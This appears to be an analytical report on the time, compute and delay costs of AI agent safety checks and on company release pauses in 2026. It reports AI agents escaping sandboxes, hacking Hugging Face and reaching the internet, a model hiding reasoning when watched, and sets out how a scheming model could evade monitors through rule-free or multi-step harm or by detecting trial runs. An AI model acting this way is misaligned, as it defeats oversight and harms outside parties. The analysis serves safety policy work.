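A team that hasn't measured its own traffic can't assume that any of these rates applies to it. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% assumes that users were right to approve the actions, but some users may have carelessly approved actions that were rightly refused. Ji and colleagues tested an early version of auto mode in April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

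A team whose prompts are often vague would be interrupted more often. If 31.9% of harmless actions were blocked, independently of one another, an agent would reach three blocks in a row after about 44 actions on average and go back to asking a person. No real session consists entirely of ambiguous actions, but the calculation suggests that writing clearer instructions is an easy way to recover lost work, since the classifier reads the user's messages to decide what the user has authorised.

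Better evidence can also reduce needless blocks. When Wu and colleagues gave their approver only the conversation and the proposed command, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When they added a short report of what the command had done in the disposable copy, it blocked 1.0%, and the agent also did less damage on the dangerous tasks. A model's prediction of the command's effects reduced the damage but left needless blocks at 61.8%, apparently because the approver stayed unsure. A developer who finds a classifier too cautious can therefore give it better evidence instead of loosening it.

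### What a check costs in time and compute

The software that intercepts an agent's actions, passes them to monitors and applies the verdict adds almost no delay. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) found that it added about 0.7 milliseconds to a simple workflow, or 1.1 milliseconds with one monitor attached. Eight monitors added less than a millisecond at the point where the agent calls a tool. These monitors returned a verdict immediately without analysing anything, so the figures exclude the time that analysis would take.

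The delay comes from the second model, Caper's approver. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it took a median of 3.2 seconds, and one approval in twenty took longer than 6.4 seconds. That is nearly 3,000 times Ferrando's figure for one monitor, although the two ran on different machines and tasks. Trying out the command added about half a second if the approver allowed it and 1.5 seconds if the system had to undo it. With about ten approvals per task, the agent waited roughly half a minute for decisions.

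Smaller models can be much quicker. Wu and colleagues measured a median of 0.3 seconds for Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier from Alibaba, and 0.6 seconds for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A checker that used fixed rules and consulted a model only in unclear cases took almost no time. But despite its speed, Qwen3Guard blocked no commands in the tasks with hidden harms.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's description of its reviewer states how much delay it adds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the classifier "may have a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". To limit this impact, file reads and edits inside the project never go to the classifier, and most other actions pass the quick first stage and skip the second. The second stage reads nearly the same prompt as the first, so it can reuse most of the processing. If Auto-review took as long as Caper's approver,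 its 720 verdicts would add about 38 minutes to the 10,000 actions, compared with 24 hours of waiting for people in the earlier example.

The compute cost of approvals depends on which models do the work and the checking. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent used about half a cent of model time per task and Caper's approver used 1.35 cents, two and a half times as much. The ratio was high because the agent ran on an inexpensive model. With a frontier model as the agent, the same approver might add only a few percent to the cost. Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier and now covers that cost itself.

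Monitoring after the fact avoids the wait but still uses compute. OpenAI's asynchronous system generally screens activity with probes that need little compute and uses more on the cases they flag, according to NDTV Profit, although internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to a reviewer model. OpenAI estimates that its new continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Monitoring therefore takes about a sixth of the total compute (20 of every 120 units), rather than the fifth of a computing cluster that eWeek describes.

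This spending does not protect against an action as it happens. In a March 2026 report on an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitor, SecurityBrief New Zealand said that lower latency could eventually allow checks before actions run. That version had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months from tens of millions of coding sessions, and many of them came from deliberate red-teaming. At no more than about one alert per 10,000 sessions, paying people to read them would have been a minor expense. A monitor that also blocked actions would need to be faster and nearly as accurate, because each false alarm would stop someone's work instead of adding an alert to a review queue.

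### Why OpenAI's code reviewer lets some bugs through

OpenAI faced the same choice with a model that reads proposed code changes and comments on possible bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company accepted "modestly reduced recall" (recall is the share of real problems a checker finds) in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy.

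They judge each possible comment by its expected value to the developer:

*chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of later work, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 29% sure. If a correct comment would save 100 hours instead, commenting is worthwhile at about one chance in 300. The threshold for commenting should therefore depend on the size of the potential loss, and a threshold that suits ordinary bugs will be much too high for sabotage.

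At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The other comments were not all wrong, since an author may agree with a comment and decide the problem isn't worth fixing. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud-based coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a code change. Developers can write instructions telling the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical faults, as many findings as possible, or something in between.

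OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it uses automated checks to train models. It accepts oversensitive checks in order to catch as many errors as possible, because no engineer has to stop and read each alarm. By the same reasoning, an asynchronous monitor could flag more than a synchronous one if another model sorted the alarms before they reached a person.

### Why a check against scheming would cost more

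OpenAI says that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". Trębacz and colleagues explain that a model that hides its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. Nearly 93% of the 10,000 actions counted were inside the sandbox. Auto-review disrupts little work largely because it leaves those actions alone, so its three interruptions don't measure how much work would be disrupted by a safeguard that would pass a control review.

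In tests, Auto-review refused 99.3% of invented attacks that tried to run hostile code or steal data through planted instructions, and 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped its task. These tests don't measure how it would fare against a model that had worked out what the reviewer lets through. OpenAI's red team, made up of people and automated attackers, found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The company recommends other monitoring alongside it, including of the model's written reasoning.

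Auto mode has a similar blind spot because its classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project. In Ji and colleagues' test, these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. With these edits included, auto mode missed 81.0% of the forbidden actions. It did worst on clean-up tasks, missing 92.9%, because agents that couldn't find the expected command edited the underlying files instead. Those agents weren't trying to evade detection, but a scheming model could do the same thing on purpose.

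Anthropic tuned its classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, though it argues that blocking a harmful action works whatever the motive. That is true of any action that breaks one of the classifier's rules. The classifier also ignores the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. But a scheming model would look for harmful actions that break no rule, or spread the harm over several steps that each look innocent. Wu and colleagues list the second tactic among the attacks that Caper might not withstand, along with a program that detects the trial run and behaves well until it is over.

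The figures above allow a rough estimate of how much work a stricter check would delay or block. If a second model reviewed all 10,000 of the Codex actions before they ran, at 3.2 seconds each, the agents would wait a total of almost nine hours instead of 38 minutes. The reviewer would also have to block actions on weaker evidence. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions instead of 17%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls instead of 0.4%. Over 10,000 harmless actions, that is 850 needless blocks instead of 40. A developer could reduce the waiting by checking file reads afterwards and holding back only actions that are hard to undo, but would then need a red team to find out whether a hostile model could do serious harm with the actions that aren't held back.

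## Release delays and how much delay developers have accepted

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped training runs or held back models while they worked on safeguards. Most of these delays lasted between 11 days and four months. None concerned a single scaffold release, but they are still useful evidence of how much delay developers will accept for safety, because a company that waits loses research time, sales or both, and a slow control review would cause the same losses on a smaller scale.

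### The pledge Anthropic dropped

TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes the original Responsible Scaling Policy as a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until Anthropic had strong enough safety measures. In February 2026, Version 3 dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone while rivals with weaker safeguards carried on, the world might be no safer. It therefore no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

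OpenAI had already made a similar exception in its 2025 safety framework, which allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in an open letter that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

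In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, it finished training the first Claude and decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had hoped to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and one began anyway. TIME estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

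A much shorter delay was also hard to accept. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic tested the model for almost a week, found it less capable than feared, and released it slightly late. Amodei was completing a large funding round at the time and called the decision to delay painful.

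### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which held answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

By the time of that announcement, OpenAI had also cut off its own staff's access to the long-running model that had posted on GitHub. No law required it to do so, according to Transformer. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety researcher, later wrote that the company had improved its safeguards and redeployed the model internally. The public learned of the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it happened.

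After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI barred frontier models in its research clusters from any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later opened a more limited route for running code and assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume. Early in August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next flagship model. It then paused all Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

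On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a larger pause, in which it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also delaying its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to test the models' behavior and the safeguards. Rodriguez puts that second delay at a few weeks and calls it an expensive decision. OpenAI acknowledged that the higher standards had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. It limited the disruption by moving safety and alignment work to the secured environments first, while many other workloads waited.

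The new rules also allow for many shorter pauses. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A harmless training run can therefore stop because nobody cleared the alert in time.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after the model in training reached the internet. It stopped the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. Training and internal use resumed on October 1, which was 11 days after the pause began according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it would not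 resume training the model involved, so it also gave up the rest of that run.

Of the year's delays, this pause most resembles a control review. Teams of agents attacked OpenAI's research environments, and some found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. The exercise therefore benefited other companies too. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

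The 11 days included repairs as well as testing. A developer that budgets only for the review may therefore underestimate the delay.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It halted the rollout on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On November 18, more than seven weeks later, OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

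OpenAI had been less cautious with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers found that the model could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Those doubts didn't delay the release, whereas evidence of misbehavior did delay GPT-6.1 Astra. A control review can also be inconclusive, so a developer would have to decide in advance whether an inconclusive result blocks the release.

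### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

On November 30, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, so the later stages move back too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

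Anthropic's delay in training its next AI model will last at least six weeks. The company will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic has separately postponed the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Amodei wrote that the setbacks to internal and commercial launches had led to "costly delays", Scripps News reports.

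WPXI reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On his figures, Anthropic is giving up about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers, if those developers keep moving at the same speed. It could lose a larger share of any lead over OpenAI.

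A company that delays releasing a finished model falls less far behind than one that stops development, because it can keep building the next model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed their releases, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen. The American companies would still lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese rivals. This argument assumes that American developers all wait, because one that waits alone can still lose customers to an American rival.

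Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens of other technical employees to this work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Over six weeks, 100 people supply 600 person-weeks of labour, the same amount as 100 control reviews of six person-weeks each. Most will probably work on improving safeguards, and few may have the skills of a red team, but the transfers show that a large developer can find staff for safety when it gives the work priority.

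The other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work can begin as soon as the company clears the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic might lengthen it. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities.

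METR's recent work at Anthropic can be used to estimate roughly how much progress the company would lose during the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably comes from the company's own use of AI. If the wait took away all of that help, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate, and Anthropic would lose 5.6 days of progress in 14. METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, gives a loss of 2.6 to 7.5 days. The true loss should be much smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model. METR also considers its evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

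Internal use is becoming more valuable at OpenAI too. Transformer reports that over six months the company increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold. The more a developer's research depends on its agents, the more the developer loses when it stops them or when a new scaffold for them has to wait for a review.

Anthropic filed a prospectus on October 26, before its stock market listing in November. In it, according to Tech Trenches, the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights.

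### Whether the companies would have waited anyway

OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays came after a series of incidents and growing public pressure, so a sceptic could say the companies had little choice. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports the view that Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September, was a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". Other critics thought slowing down was far too little and wanted AI development to stop.

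Tech Trenches makes a more detailed case against the November announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more ten days before the listing. The share price closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, which gives little sign that investors saw a six-week delay as a serious cost.

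The share price is the weakest part of this case. An index provider was adding Anthropic's stock that day, so index funds had to buy it, and Tech Trenches concedes it can't say how much of the rise came from the essay. The prospectus makes it harder to believe that Anthropic invented the delay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the point about products is a good one, because Anthropic accepted its longest current delay on a model it had not started to train, while many of the models that now bring in revenue reached customers.

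OpenAI said in August that its changes were part of a wider tightening as models become more capable, not solely a response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the six-week delay. He added that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. For example, it held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June, which he thinks probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice.

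OpenAI's reply is plausible for August, when its tests of Astra had raised a new concern. It is less plausible for September, because OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the incident. Anthropic's six-week delay had no such immediate cause, but it followed the July disclosure that its models had hacked three organisations.

For scaffold releases, whether companies will wait when nothing has gone wrong matters more than why they waited in these cases. Most of the 2026 delays were one-off responses to a particular model or problem. Apart from OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews, which have no fixed length, the only recurring delay is Anthropic's 14-day wait. That wait is among the shortest, applies to only one use of the model, and is still an experiment. A six-week delay to one training run is weak evidence that a developer would accept even a few days' delay before every scaffold release.

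### Why the same wait weighs more on a scaffold

If a company releases a model every four months, a two-week wait is about 11% of the time between releases. If it releases a scaffold every week, the same wait is twice the time between releases, and the team will have finished two newer versions before the first one ships. The table compares five of the delays with release intervals in the same way, and its last column uses the earlier estimate of 96 stable Codex versions a year.

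| Delay | Share of a four-month model cycle | Weekly scaffold releases in that time | Stable Codex versions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause, 11 days | 9% | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic's wait before capabilities research, 14 days | 11% | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, six weeks | 34% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, seven weeks by mid-November | 40% | 7 | 13 |
| Mythos, about four months | 100% | 17 | 32 |

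Even with these figures, delaying scaffold versions could cost less money than delaying models. A team can build the next version while the last one waits, so with enough reviewers it could still ship every week, with each version two weeks late. A new scaffold version is also usually worth much less than a new model. If a new model is worth 100 a week more than the old one, and a new scaffold version is worth 1 a week more, a two-week wait costs 200 per model and 2 per scaffold version. Over a year, that adds up to 600 for three models and 104 for 52 scaffold versions.

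A two-week wait before each release would slow the scaffold team's learning more than a model developer's. Engineers often decide what to change next by watching how people use the current version. If a team takes a week to build a version and needs feedback on it before starting another, it can complete 52 rounds a year without the wait but only 17 with it. A model developer on a four-month cycle would go from three rounds to about 2.7. Most teams start on the next version while they wait and would lose less than this, but a team that relies on quick feedback would still lose much more than one that trains models.

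A shortage of reviewers makes the wait longer. If one review team spends two weeks on each review, it can approve only one version every two weeks. A change that is ready when a review starts waits two weeks, while one that arrives a week later waits three because it has to join the next review. The average for these two changes is two and a half weeks. Each review also covers two weeks of edits, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

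A developer could instead decide how much delay it will accept in a year and divide that among its releases. If it allowed six weeks, as Anthropic has for one pretraining run, and the delays didn't overlap, a scaffold released weekly could wait about 19 hours per release, and one released every working day could wait about four hours. Automated tests could fit into either period, but a three-week review could not.

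Anthropic's 14-day rule delays one risky use of a new model and allows others. A scaffold team could also limit disruption this way, by letting employees use a new version immediately for low-risk work but keeping it away from production systems for two weeks. The team would still get early feedback, and if the version had opened a gap in the controls, the agent would have less chance to do serious harm through it. Repairs to monitors or sandboxes could skip the wait, as safety research does at Anthropic, but someone would have to decide which edits count as repairs. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line between safety and capabilities research for itself, and a scaffold team with a deadline would have an obvious reason to define repairs broadly.

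## When the overhead leads teams to skip or shrink a review

A team that finds a safety check too slow can avoid much of the delay without openly cancelling the check. The table lists five ways to do this and the trace each one leaves.

| What people do | What they save | What the records show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a safeguard off | All the waiting | A changed setting, if anyone logs settings |
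| Approve without reading | The reviewer's attention | A complete set of approvals |
| Shorten a test | Labour and some of the delay | A pass, with little sign of how hard anyone looked |
| Exempt a category of work | Every review in that category | No missing review, because no rule required one |
| Batch many changes into one release | All but one of the reviews | One review that covers every change |

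After any of the last four shortcuts, a developer could truthfully report that every required review took place. Some of these shortcuts are reasonable for a trivial edit or an urgent fix. A shortcut becomes a problem when people choose it because the review is slow rather than because the risk is low.

### How users respond to permission prompts

The best numbers on skipped reviews come from individual users of coding agents. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission checks, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in it. About 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

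Others exempt themselves by writing a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limits.

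OpenAI has seen similar behavior with Codex. Trębacz and colleagues describe users responding to frequent approval requests by switching to Full Access mode (which removes the sandbox's limits), writing rules that are too permissive, or approving commands they don't fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

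The risk of switching off a safeguard depends on the model. In Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection tests, switching from Auto-review to Full Access mode more than tripled the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, to 19.03%. Against Anthropic's newest models, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, even with permission checks bypassed. A model that resists these outside attacks could still do harm of its own accord, though a Claude user who never saw an attack succeed might reasonably conclude that the checks were a nuisance.

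This evidence is only suggestive of how release teams behave. A user decides alone, in seconds, and often for one computer, and a user working in a disposable virtual machine may lose nothing by bypassing the prompts. A release team has managers, written procedures and more time to think, but it also has deadlines, and its mistakes can harm people outside the company.

### Days instead of weeks

Evidence about organisations is thinner and comes mostly from accounts given to reporters. In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

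A developer can also shrink a test by restricting access. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that its usage limits stop them from running large evaluations in the time they have. A ten-day testing period may then include only two or three days of actual testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says both problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies don't have to give testers access, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

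Axios doesn't say how many testers complained, and those testers were checking models for dangerous capabilities, not scaffolds for gaps in control. To estimate the effect of a shorter test, suppose a red team finds the same share of the remaining gaps each day, and that 15 working days are enough to find 80% of all gaps. In three days it would find about 28%. The real figure would probably be lower, since the team would spend part of the three days learning the system.

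Skilled reviewers can make up for some lost time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a campaign in which red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built one in about ten hours of manual work, although the jailbreak needed repeated attempts to succeed and the two groups worked on different test sets. A short review by very skilled people can therefore show that a safeguard fails, but it is much weaker evidence that the safeguard holds, which a release gate has to establish.

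### David Robinson's account

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and its current Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his central complaint, that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the necessary care.

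David Robinson criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. In an interview carried by WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but that agents that act in the world need much more rigor and redundancy. He wants AI companies to work like commercial airports, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster.

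He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were always busy with the current project, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. If a safety team spends all its time getting the next launch through the existing checks, it has no time to make those checks faster or better, so they stay slow and the pressure to shorten them grows.

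OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The pauses in August and September partly support this. Current employees were divided. thezvi quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. Roon defended iterative deployment as a massive success, because it may be how the industry learns that further scaling is too dangerous. Miles Brundage, who regrets having helped to spread the idea, objects more narrowly to shipping with flaws the company already knows about, because this speeds up releases but not learning.

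Scaffold teams can use that objection as a practical test by asking whether the review would have found, in-house, the same failures that appear after release. If so, the team gains only time by releasing before the review has finished.

Robinson was well placed to see the pace of launches, but he isn't a programmer, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out, so he was less able to judge the engineering. His complaint is also about a whole culture, which makes it weak evidence of how often anyone at OpenAI shortened or skipped a particular check.

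### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can avoid a safeguard requirement by reading its own rule narrowly. Critics accuse OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released on February 5, 2026.

It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the framework's safeguards against people who might misuse the model for hacking. The dispute is over a second set, meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that the High rating also triggered these safeguards and that OpenAI released the model without them. This matters legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s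 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI says it complied. In the system card, it calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement.

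Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI clearly didn't neglect testing in general, since its red-teamers spent 3,526 hours on one part of the misuse safeguards, or about 88 working weeks for one person. Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception. OpenAI's reading of the rule also makes sense as policy, because a model that can't sustain a long plan is less likely to carry out complicated sabotage.

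But OpenAI admits that it had no robust test for long-horizon autonomy and relied on substitutes. It says the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggest that this autonomy had improved. It also says its asynchronous internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use, so if the critics read the clause correctly, the monitoring could not have satisfied it. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, yet it accepted weak evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

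The timing is the hardest part to defend, because OpenAI published its interpretation together with the model, when a stricter reading would have been burdensome. It may well have meant the rule that way all along, but outsiders couldn't check. A scaffold team could run into the same problem more often, because an exemption for agents that can't work independently for long may stop applying as soon as someone adds better memory.

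Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that the Midas Project has since also accused OpenAI of publishing no risk levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra under the Frontier Governance Framework, although the framework calls for them. OpenAI disputes this too and says it complies with California law. It assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate assessment for loss of control.

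### Batching changes into fewer releases

Batching seems the least harmful of the five shortcuts. A team that must review every release can save up ten edits and review them together. This has the advantage of letting the red team see how the edits interact.

Reviewing edits in batches gives the red team more to check in each review. If each edit has a 1% chance of opening a gap, a release with ten edits has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. Ten edits also form 45 pairs, and the two edits in any pair might be safe separately but dangerous together. If the red team gets the same two days it used to get for a single edit, it has a tenth as much time for each one.

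A failed review also holds up all ten edits, including nine that may be harmless. To find the cause, engineers can remove half the edits, test again, and keep halving the remaining set. For ten edits, this takes up to four more tests if the failure recurs reliably and has a single cause. If two edits cause it jointly, the first split may separate them and make the failure disappear, which engineers under pressure to ship might mistake for a fix.

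### What DORA found about approval boards

The best-known research on slow approvals concerns ordinary software. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google, surveys software teams about how they build and release their products. In the book *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported on more than 23,000 responses from four years of these surveys.

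The researchers asked how teams approve changes before they go live. A team might need approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, for every change or only for high-risk ones. It might instead rely on review by fellow engineers, or have no approval process. The researchers compared the answers with four measures that the respondents also reported: how often the team releases, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail. A change fails if it degrades the service or needs a repair.

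Teams that needed outside approval did worse on the first three measures, and their changes failed no less often. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better overall. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that heavier approval leads to larger, less frequent releases, each with more that can go wrong.

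A survey like this can't establish cause. A company that has just suffered a bad outage may set up an approval board in response, and slow companies are often large or heavily regulated, which could also explain their slowness. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own teams.

A bigger obstacle to applying the result here is that the failure measure counts common, visible problems. Suppose 1,000 teams each ship 50 releases a year, that 10% of releases fail in some ordinary way, and that one in 100,000 causes severe harm. That makes 5,000 ordinary failures a year and one severe harm every two years. A review that halved the severe harms would prevent one every four years, which could justify an enormous expense. But the overall failure rate would hardly change, so the survey would show only that the review board slowed releases with almost no benefit. If a scheming model exploited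 a gap without being detected, the figures wouldn't include it at all.

An approval board usually reads a description of a change and signs it off, whereas in a control review a red team attacks the changed system. DORA's results are therefore poor evidence on whether a control review would catch an important problem, though they give good reason to expect that a slow review will delay releases and encourage batching.

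### When skipping pays

A team that acted only on its own costs and penalties would skip a review when

*review cost + delay cost > chance of consequences × size of consequences*

A team that skips a review risks consequences such as a fine, a lost customer or a manager's anger. Suppose a review costs $10,000 and takes two days, and each day of delay costs $50,000. Skipping it saves $110,000. If the chance of consequences is 1%, they would have to exceed $11 million for the review to be the cheaper choice. An automated check that costs $1,000 to run and takes an hour comes to about $3,083 with the delay, counting the hour as a twenty-fourth of a day, so the consequences would only have to exceed about $308,000.

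Delay accounts for $10 million of the full review's $11 million cost. Cutting the wait from two days to an hour would lower the total to about $1.2 million, even if each review still cost $10,000.

Real penalties can easily be lower than these amounts. Capital gives the maximum fine under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. At a 1% chance of that fine, the expected loss is $10,000, which justifies the automated check but not the full review. The chance would have to reach 11% to justify the full review.

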